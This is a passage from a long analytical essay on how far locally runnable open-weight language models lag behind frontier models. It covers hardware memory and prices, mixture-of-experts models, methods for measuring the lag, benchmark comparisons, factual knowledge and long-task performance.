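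A home machine can run a large model much faster if the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. RigBase gives the total as 180 billion. The difference probably comes from a large lookup table, which can stay on the SSD, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Unsloth also reports that the model needs 112 GB at 4 bits and is particularly well suited to Macs and the DGX Spark. RigBase lists a small desktop with AMD's Strix Halo chip and 128 GB of shared memory that ran the model entirely in memory at 69 tokens per second. A dense model of that size, which uses all its parameters for each token, would run at two or three tokens per second.

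Gaming cards can also run these models with some of the experts in the computer's main memory. The card holds the parts that every token needs, and perhaps the experts that tokens use most often. InsiderLLM's *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (2026) reports that a GTX 1650, an old card with 4 GB, ran a 35B mixture-of-experts model at 20 tokens per second with nearly all its expert layers in main memory. By RigBase's figures, an RTX 5090 ran a 55 GB version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next this way at 159 tokens per second, with the help of speculative decoding.

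These results weaken the rule that a model has to fit on the card. Epoch AI counts only models that fit entirely in the card's memory. It acknowledges that this puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, and estimates that allowing slower or more heavily compressed setups would modestly shorten the lag it reports. That estimate dates from August 2025, before these results, and may now be too low.

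When even main memory is too small for a model, software can read experts from the SSD as tokens need them. Willison (2026) describes hobbyists who ran a 397B model on a machine with 48 GB and a trillion-parameter model on a 96 GB MacBook. The 397B model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, or about 4.3 GB at 2 bits. A fast laptop SSD reads 17.5 GB per second, so it could supply about four tokens per second if every expert came from the SSD. According to *Zero Python, Zero Frameworks, 397 Billion Parameters* (2026), the model ran at 5.7 tokens per second, presumably because some experts were already in memory. At 2 bits, though, it garbled the structured text it needs to call other programs, and the usable 4-bit version was slower. The same model ran at 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone.

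How overtrained a mixture-of-experts model appears also depends on whether its active or total parameters are counted. Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, so 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model with 6 billion active parameters on about 28 trillion tokens. That is about 4,600 tokens per active parameter, but only about 220 per total parameter if the model has 125 billion in all. Comparisons with the Chinchilla ratio therefore need to specify which count was used.

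### What the money buys

For a dense model on a gaming card, price per gigabyte matters most. The table uses Nvidia's US launch prices for its top gaming card of each generation, with the card's ceiling for a 4-bit model under Epoch AI's assumptions:

| Card | Launch | Price | Memory | Memory per $1,000 | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 24 GB | 16 GB | 27B |
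| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 24 GB | 15 GB | 27B |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 32 GB | 16 GB | 42B |

Memory per dollar did not grow between 2020 and 2025. The largest model per dollar grew 3 to 4 percent a year, or 8 to 9 percent after US inflation, because the cache and overhead take up a smaller share of a larger card. Someone with $1,600 to spend could not run a larger dense model on a new top card in 2025 than in 2020. The RTX 5090 also often sold above its launch price. At $2,500, it offers about 13 GB per $1,000, less than the card from 2020. But bandwidth per dollar improved by about 9 percent a year at launch prices, so the same model ran faster.

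Epoch AI has estimated that the arithmetic performance of machine-learning chips per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, which would roughly triple it over the period in the table. That trend helps companies that train models or serve thousands of users at once. But a person running one model for one conversation is usually limited by memory or bandwidth, and extra arithmetic performance does little to help with either. A forecast that applies the 30 percent figure to the size of model a home machine can run will therefore be far too optimistic.

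*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. Since memory didn't increase, nearly all of the improvement came from better models and compression, while faster chips added speed.

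Small desktop machines with shared memory suddenly increased the size of model that buyers could run for about $2,000. In 2025 the American company Framework offered one with AMD's Strix Halo chip and 128 GB for $1,999, excluding storage. Nvidia's DGX Spark, also with 128 GB, went on sale that October at $3,999. The Framework machine has about four times as much memory per dollar as an RTX 5090, but a seventh of the bandwidth. The largest mixture-of-experts model that fits on a machine costing about $2,000 therefore grew from about 27 billion to 220 billion total parameters in a little over two years. An annual growth rate based on this increase would be misleading, because it reflects a one-time move to a different kind of machine.

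From autumn 2025, chipmakers moved production towards memory for AI data centres, and prices for ordinary memory climbed steeply. The market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

Higher memory prices add the most to the cost of large-memory machines, which suit mixture-of-experts models. If memory costs $5 more per gigabyte, a manufacturer pays $160 more for the memory in a 32 GB card and $640 more for the memory in a 128 GB desktop. The largest configurations may also disappear. Apple sold the M3 Ultra version of its Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB in 2025, but *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* (Viticci, 2026) describes a top model with 256 GB. For a buyer in December 2026, current shop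 prices are therefore a better guide than launch prices.

For a forecast, I would assume that a fixed budget buys little or no extra memory each year until prices fall. This also favours overtraining, which increases when training budgets grow faster than the memory in home computers.

### A 145B model on a laptop

On 12 November 2026 the company Edge0 (2026) released Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active. The company says the model runs on a laptop with peak memory use of 29 GB and generates more than 80 tokens per second. The ordinary memory formula gives 78 GB for the parameters alone at 4 bits.

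Edge0 describes several ways to reduce memory use. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices (tables of parameters), and each expert has only a small set of its own parameters. The most frequently used experts stay in the graphics chip's memory, and a library of about 40 GB sits in system memory. Another 48 GB or so of vocabulary data stays on the SSD until it is needed for a token. The main processor and graphics chip work in parallel, and speculative decoding uses each reading of the parameters for several tokens.

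The library and the vocabulary data together come to 88 GB, or about 4.9 bits for each of the 145 billion parameters, which is close to ordinary 4-bit storage. If the 145 billion include the vocabulary data, more than half of the model is on the SSD. The parameter count would then be less impressive than it sounds, because a model looks up only small parts of a vocabulary table for each token.

The speed is plausible on a powerful laptop. At 4 bits, the 10 billion active parameters take up 5.4 GB, which the laptop must read for every token. That limits an M4 Max to about 100 tokens per second before speculative decoding, and a basic M4 to 22. Edge0 reports a typical power draw of about 120 watts. The largest laptop batteries hold about 100 watt-hours, so the model would empty one in less than an hour.

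The 29 GB memory peak is harder to explain. On an Apple laptop, the graphics chip and the rest of the system share one pool of memory, so a 40 GB library in system memory should push the total well past that. The peak may leave out file data that the operating system keeps in spare memory and can discard. If so, a laptop with 32 GB might still run the model, but it would read from the SSD far more often and generate text more slowly. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026), a German report from the day after the release, notes that Edge0 does not give the configuration of its test laptop. The company's example machine has 48 GB.

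Edge0-145B is based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to KIberblick, and tests of that Alibaba model show how much speed can depend on memory. InsiderLLM ran it on a machine with 32 GB of main memory and got 8.7 tokens per second, with about 25 MiB read from the SSD for every token. Better software can reduce this slowdown. *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, 2026) reports that streaming experts directly from the SSD came within 6 percent of the generation speed of Strata, a specialised program for running these models.

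Outsiders had not tested Edge0's quality claims when KIberblick wrote. Edge0 reports 64.6 on DeepSWE 1.1, a programming benchmark, and 86.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. These scores, and most of those it gives for rival models, come from its own tests, and it had not yet published the technical report describing those tests. Edge0's earlier, much smaller model gives some idea of how much compression might reduce quality. Edge0 says that model's 4-bit version stayed within 2.8 points of the uncompressed one, and scored above it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

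An independent test could settle most of this. The tester would run the released 4-bit version on a laptop with a stated chip and 32 GB of memory, record how much it reads from the SSD, and measure its speed at the start of a conversation and again 30,000 tokens in. The tester should also run the benchmarks on that version, because a score from a less compressed copy is weak evidence of what the laptop can do.

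## Measuring the lag from model release dates

A machine's memory and bandwidth determine which models count as local. Measuring the lag also requires choosing a benchmark and a rule for comparing release dates, and these choices can change the measured lag as much as the hardware does.

### Ways to compare release dates

Let F(t) be the highest score any frontier model had reached by date t, and L(t) the highest score any model in the local class had reached by then. Both rise in steps as developers release better models.

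The *look-back lag* is the age of the best score that a local machine can now match:

look-back lag = t − (first date when F reached L(t))

The *waiting time* for a particular frontier score s runs forwards:

waiting time = (first date when L reached s) − (first date when F reached s)

The look-back lag is the useful measure for someone who wants to know what a home machine can do today. Knowing when one will match today's best model requires the waiting time, which nobody can measure until the match happens.

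Another method fits a straight line through each group's scores and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. If both lines rise by b points a year and the local one is g points lower, the lag is g/b years. For example, a gap of 10 points is a lag of six months if both lines rise by 20 points a year. A single lucky score affects this estimate less. If the lines have different slopes, the distance changes over time, so the average lag depends on the period measured.

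### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI's August 2025 study is still the main published measurement of the lag for consumer hardware. Epoch included open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's best gaming card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 arrived. These limits are based on the memory needed for a 4-bit model and a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

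Epoch AI looked for the strongest models within those limits on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in February 2025, and in results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It preferred scores from Artificial Analysis, then scores from Epoch AI's own tests, then scores reported by developers, which tend to be slightly higher. It left out models with no score from any of these sources. Omitting a strong model would make the measured lag longer.

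Epoch AI used four measures of performance. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are exams, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, including those two. LM Arena shows people answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one line to the leading frontier models and another to the leading local models, then averaged the distance between them:

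| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The first three figures agree closely, but they are not independent, because the index includes both exams. LM Arena is the only measure based on a different kind of evidence, and the lag it shows is nearly twice as long.

The lag on LM Arena also changed a lot over time, which the average doesn't show. On the fitted lines, local models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so the gap shrank by 45 points a year, or nearly seven months of frontier progress. If the lag was 12.4 months at the middle of the two years of data, it was about 19 months in August 2023 and about 6 in August 2025. The lines summarise those two years reasonably well but can't be used to predict later ones. Extending them would put local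 models ahead of the frontier by mid-2026, which is impossible because the frontier is by definition the best public model.

Exam scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a curve that levels off makes more sense for them than a straight line. Epoch AI tried such a curve and got very similar lags.

Epoch AI has not updated the study. Its list of work in this area, *Open-weight models*, includes several later measurements, but they cover open-weight models of any size.

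### Matching one model by hand

Anyone can check a lag by comparing the release dates of a local model and the first frontier model to score at least as high. Alibaba released Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, a mixture-of-experts model with about 31 billion total parameters, on 29 July 2025. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score among the local models in Epoch AI's data. The first frontier model to score at least 53 was OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which scored 55 and came out on 30 January 2025, 180 days (about six months) earlier.

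The result is sensitive to small changes in score. OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, scored 52. If the Qwen model had scored one point lower, its match would have been o1 and the lag 236 days. On the other three measures, o1 is the match because it was the first frontier model to score at least as high as the Qwen model. It scored 75 on GPQA Diamond, 84 on MMLU-Pro and 1,398 on LM Arena, compared with 71, 81 and 1,382 for the Qwen model.

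The version that people run at home probably scores slightly lower. Artificial Analysis tests uncompressed models on servers, and the Hugging Face article on laptops estimates that 4-bit storage usually lowers an ordinary dense model's score by 1 to 3 points on a later version of the index. With a loss of that size, the Qwen model would match o1 instead, so eight months is the better estimate for someone running it on a gaming card.

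Matching also makes local models look better just after the frontier jumps. When o1 came out, the best GPQA Diamond score rose from 62 to 75. In February 2025 s1.1-32B, a model from Stanford and other research groups, scored 63.6. The first frontier model to reach that score was o1, so the look-back lag was only 68 days, even though s1.1-32B was 11 points behind o1. Yet no local model in Epoch AI's data had matched o1's 75 by August 2025, more than eight months after o1 came out. The closest was LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, with 74.

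Leaving unfinished waits like this one out of the average makes it too short, because longer waits are more likely to be unfinished.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most later measurements have no hardware limit. The most recent, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures the lag from the release of the first public proprietary model with at least the same score to the date when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model was available by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's release and 177 days before 3 December.

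The Kimi figures show why the day of measurement matters. The look-back lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so release-day figures are the lowest. If each new leading open-weight model arrives six months behind the frontier and is surpassed four months later, the lag averages eight months.

Epoch AI avoids this problem in its four-month estimate for early 2026 by calculating a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaging the results. It compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and resamples the data to account for uncertainty in the scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

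The two rules can give different lags for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from about 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind on its release day. The looser rule can match it with a more recent frontier model, because several have uncertainty ranges that overlap with its own. Neither rule is wrong, but a forecaster who takes a four-month lag from one study and a six-month lag from another may mistake a difference in rules for a change over time.

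Results can also depend on the version of an index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to every model it compared, including old ones. Of 324 open-weight models, only 23 had set a new high for the group when they came out. Their lags ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, matched with Claude 3 Opus, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

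The long lag for DeepSeek V3 may partly reflect the difficulty of the newer tests. Version 4.1 uses tests chosen to separate the best models of 2026, and yaroslavvb notes that the weakest older models score so low on them that their order is partly noise. *Is the Future of AI Local?*, a blog post from early 2026, uses MMLU-Pro scores instead and puts DeepSeek V3 only about seven months behind GPT-4o and about six behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

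Raw scores from different versions aren't comparable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 49 on the version that Epoch AI used in August 2025, but the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 33 on version 4.0, according to the Hugging Face article.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, fitted a trend line to the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag was shrinking so fast that the line reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin then repeated the calculation for all 18 benchmarks and indexes available from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag was almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the others grew moderately. The Intelligence Index can therefore give the impression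 that open-weight models are catching up everywhere when most of the gain is in programming.

### The objection that benchmarks belong to eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject measuring every model with one set of tests. "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era," they write. Test makers design a benchmark to distinguish between the models of their day, developers improve on it until nearly every good model does well, and people then lose interest in it. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and *agentic* models, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, and give each era its own benchmarks. For the first era they used GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro, and compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

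They find that the lag moves in cycles. A frontier company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then other developers work out how and catch up. In each new era, open-weight models took about half as long to match the era's first closed model as they had in the previous era.

The objection applies to Epoch AI's gaming-card study, whose data begin before OpenAI's reasoning models and end well after them. A straight line through that period smooths over the jump from 62 to 75 on GPQA Diamond. But the halving rests on only three eras, which give three waiting times and two ratios between them. Cloutier and colleagues also chose where each era begins after seeing the results. And matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the best model available at the time of the match, which may be much stronger.

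The Progress Index that Raschka used is meant to solve the same problem without dividing history into eras. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Models run on different tests can then be compared on one scale, as long as enough models were run on both old and new tests. The index is therefore better than any single exam for measuring lags over several years, though a combined score can still hide differences between skills.

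Most measurements of particular skills put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's list gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

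Almost none of these lags applies to a home machine. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and takes up nearly 600 GB at 4 bits, more than four times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and needs about 400 GB. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a conference talk by the founder of the local-AI company Osmantic, suggests running GLM-5.2 on at least an Nvidia DGX Station, which is an expensive workstation, or a server with eight professional graphics cards.

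### The gaming-card lag in 2026

Combining Raschka's dates with scores for smaller models gives a minimum for the gaming-card lag. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses the same Progress Index. In November 2026 the highest scores in that size range were 306 for Nanbeige4.3-33B and 303 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at its highest reasoning setting. Both models fit on a 32 GB card at 4 bits. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 became the first public proprietary model to reach Ergo's score of 323, so a proprietary model had reached 306 by then. The gaming-card lag on 3 December was therefore at least 177 days, or about six months. It could be considerably longer, because an earlier proprietary model may already have reached 306.

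The measured lag depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 at its highest setting, 290 at medium, 283 at low and 262 with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off saves time but lowers the score by 41 points, more than the 31-point gap between Nanbeige4.3-33B and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag based on the highest setting applies only to people willing to wait for long answers.

An ordinary laptop is further behind. The best model on the list with fewer than ten billion parameters, K2 Horizon 7B from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored 263. That is 43 points below the best model for a gaming card but slightly above Google's Gemma 4 31B, which came out in April 2026. If no gaming-card model before Gemma had reached 263, a laptop that can run only small models was less than eight months behind a gaming card in November.

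Larger home machines had little advantage in mid-2026. The Hugging Face article compares models that run at five or more tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best in May, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 47 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, but Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, scored 46. To fit in memory, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to store most of its parameters at about 2 bits, which probably reduced its quality more than 4-bit storage reduced Qwen's.

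Epoch AI's capabilities index suggests a lag of close to a year for early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090, scores 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released in April 2025. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash on 25 February 2026, so it was at least ten months behind by the stricter matching rule. Its uncertainty range runs from 141 to 151, so the looser rule would give a shorter lag. The hosted service may also have features that the downloadable model lacks, which would make the lag longer for home users.

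### Where estimates of two years come from

Others estimate that the local lag is two years or more. In July 2026, an analysis on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, gave lags of 37, 17 and 24 months for three generations of models. It reported an average of about 25 months, though the simple average is 26. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, has also argued that the lag is years rather than months.

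Some pairs of release dates can give lags like those in the Reddit analysis. Meta released Llama 2, which came in sizes that fit home machines, 37 months after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Llama 3 8B came out 17 months after ChatGPT. QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 27B, two strong models for gaming cards, came out in March 2025, 24 months after GPT-4. These pairs are a reconstruction from the dates, and others might fit as well.

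The next table uses Epoch AI's data to calculate how long owners of a gaming card waited for a model that matched each frontier model. The waits are in months and end with the data in August 2025:

| Frontier model | Release date | GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis index | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 10 | no score | 12 |
| GPT-4 preview | November 2023 | 10 | no score | 16 |
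| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| o1 | December 2024 | over 8 | 8 | over 8 |

With these data, a few reasonable-looking changes take the answer from under seven months to two years:

1. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B equalled Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond. Claude 3 Opus was less than seven months old, so the look-back lag was under seven months.
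2. Someone waiting for the GPT-4 preview's GPQA score got it from the same Qwen model on the same day, but had waited ten months. The frontier had moved on from the preview to Claude 3 Opus in the meantime, and Qwen2.5 32B caught up with both at once.
3. On LM Arena, the first local model to match the GPT-4 preview was QwQ-32B, in March 2025. That wait was 16 months.
4. Counting from the original release of GPT-4, in March 2023, makes the wait 24 months.

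The last step is the hardest to justify. The original GPT-4 and the November preview are different models with different scores, and Gemma 2 27B matched the June 2023 version on LM Arena after 12 months. People who ask when they will have "GPT-4 at home" may not care about the distinction, but lag as defined here starts when a frontier model first reaches the score.

Changing the hardware can have the same effect. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters took 16 months instead of ten to match the GPT-4 preview on GPQA Diamond, or 24 months counting from the release of the original GPT-4. On LM Arena, no model of that size in Epoch AI's data had matched even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by August 2025, 26 months later. However, only five models that small had LM Arena scores, and the newest dated from December 2024, so this result probably reflects missing data more than what laptops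 can run.

The average lag across generations rises again if GPT-3 is the first one counted. Few companies released the parameters of strong models between 2020 and 2022, so much of the 37-month lag between GPT-3 and Llama 2 reflects what companies chose to publish. That lag is a poor guide to the next one, because several companies now regularly release models designed for home machines.

Recent scores also make a two-year look-back lag hard to defend. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 129 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out 15 months later and would fit on a gaming card, scored about 15 points higher.

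The claim is easier to defend as a prediction about waiting time. Osman expects a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on a single RTX 5090 about 18 months after his mid-2026 talk, and he calls that conservative. By yaroslavvb's measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 was 3.4 months old. Osman is an enthusiast, and even his estimate implies a wait of about 21 months between GPT-5.4's release and an equivalent model running on a gaming card. Brundage's view could also rest on abilities that benchmarks don't measure, in which case release dates and scores can't settle it.

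## What equal benchmark scores leave out

A local model that matches an old frontier model's benchmark score may still be less capable. It probably knows fewer facts, and it may do worse on long tasks. Its score may partly reflect preparation for the test.

### Facts take up parameters

A model can't work out when a small museum opened, so it has to store the year. Even if other knowledge narrows the date to the last 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put a model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters can store at most 4 GB of facts, however long it trains, and it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. Reasoning is easier to compress because one method can solve many problems.

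Li put together 1,400 questions, from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. Such a model can therefore run quickly on a laptop and still have the knowledge that comes with its full size.

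Newer models scored hardly any higher on knowledge than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers have estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves every 3.5 months. At that rate, knowledge scores would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

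A small model that matches an older one on benchmarks may still know fewer facts. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35B model, is well ahead of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But on Li's fitted line, a typical model of that size answers about 49 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o and 69 percent for GPT-4. At a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, 35B models would need more than ten years to catch up with GPT-4o, or about four years at the top of Li's uncertainty range.

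Li's method probably somewhat exaggerates the effect of model size. It discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, and the stronger reference models were mostly larger. The trend over time compares models of equal size, so this filtering should affect it less.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an explanation for why small models lose rare facts first. A model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. The model can recall a fact only if its signal, which grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training, is stronger than the interference, which shrinks as the model grows. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references were real, and fitted

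quality = σ(α log₁₀ N + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation across 16 dense models. Within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24.

On this account, overtraining should help because the model is trained on each fact more often. But Li's scores barely changed between 2023 and 2026, even though developers trained many small models on far more text in 2026, so the benefit is probably small for obscure facts.

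Longer reasoning recovers some facts, but only ones the model has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from those it stored but can't retrieve. The share never stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, and was only 2 to 5 percent for frontier models such as GPT-5. Those frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts when answering directly, but only 11 to 12 percent when they reasoned first. The gap between small and large models is wider on harder questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models can give every documented version of an answer when sources differ. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 52.4 percent for the best model above a trillion. Comparing an average with a best result overstates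 the gap but doesn't fully explain it.

### Knowledge and code need different models

The Chinchilla rule gives the best split between model size and training text for text in general. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues looked for the best split for each skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and tested them on 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks. At the same budget, the best model for factual questions was larger than the general optimum, while the best model for code was smaller and had trained on more text.

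The mix of training text explains part of this. Raising the share of code from 11 percent to more than 80 percent made the best model for code larger. But when knowledge-rich text and code made up equal shares of their respective mixes, factual questions still called for more parameters than code did.

An overtrained small model is therefore likely to gain more in programming than in factual knowledge. The study shows the direction of this effect but not its size at the extreme ratios used for local models. It used code as a stand-in for all reasoning and varied the text mix only at the smallest budget.

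Alibaba says its Qwen3.6-27B model beats the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on all major coding benchmarks (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). But on Li's line, a 397B model would still score about 19 points higher than a 27B model on factual questions.

### Preparing for the test

The benchmark tuning that Epoch AI warned about can happen without cheating. Public questions can end up in the training text, and a team that chooses among several versions of a model by benchmark score will tend to pick one that suits the benchmark.

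In 2026, open-weight models lagged nearly twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones. That comparison covers models of any size, and tuning may not be the only cause. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside companies to run open-weight models, and some of these companies run them badly.

A local model is less likely to have been prepared for a new test. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench* (November 2026) tests how well AI agents can work directly on the parameters of other language models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5, compared with 51.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 37.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen's score was close to those of two small closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (8.9) and GPT-6 Luna (6.8). These scores can't be converted into a time lag without an older frontier model's score on the same tasks. Because the test is very hard, they also don't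 show whether Qwen's low score reflects a lack of preparation or a lack of ability.

### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability grow over many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes about 60 percent of the time, and one that gets 97 percent right finishes about 22 percent of the time. A test of single steps would put them two points apart. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference in how often they finish is usually smaller.

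*AgentFloor* (2026) offers a useful comparison for measuring the lag, between models small enough for home machines and an older frontier model, GPT-5, which was nine months old when the paper came out. It tests 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks at six levels, from following instructions to planning over many steps. The best open-weight model matched GPT-5 overall, but GPT-5 did better at long planning, where no model was reliable. Local models had therefore caught up with GPT-5 for short, routine calls to other programs, but not for unsupervised work over many steps.

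SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, gives a rough estimate of how far local models lag the frontier in programming. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* includes runs in which Qwen3.6-27B scored 64.2 percent, Qwen3.8-27B 63.2 and Gemma 4 31B 61.2. Anthropic reported 62.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 14 months before Qwen3.6-27B came out. The true lag may be shorter, because other entries on the leaderboard scored higher and each of these three runs used a different agent program, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Frontier scores have since approached the maximum, with Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listing Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent on 1 September.

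Scores on general multi-step work are much lower. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested local models on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-30B completed 6.4 percent of the tasks in GAIA, which tests general assistants that use tools, and gpt-oss-120b completed 28.2 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. The study ran no closed frontier model for comparison. Its agent program may also have lowered the GAIA scores, since the much larger Qwen3-235B completed only 5.5 percent of the tasks on data-centre chips.

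Open-weight models that don't have to fit on a home machine don't necessarily lag far behind the frontier on long tasks. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could complete software tasks about as long as late-2024 frontier models could. This suggests that local models are weak on long tasks more because they are small than because they are open-weight.

Users report that local models are useful but need supervision. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, says that a graphics card for running Qwen models paid for itself within two or three months at a small software company. He still doesn't trust the models to work alone, because they get stuck in loops and make things up, especially when quantized to fit a consumer card. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, estimates that Gemma 4 26B on a four-year-old Mac has about 75 percent of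 the accuracy and speed of frontier models in agentic coding, but describes this kind of judgement as a personal impression.

### How many questions need more than a local model

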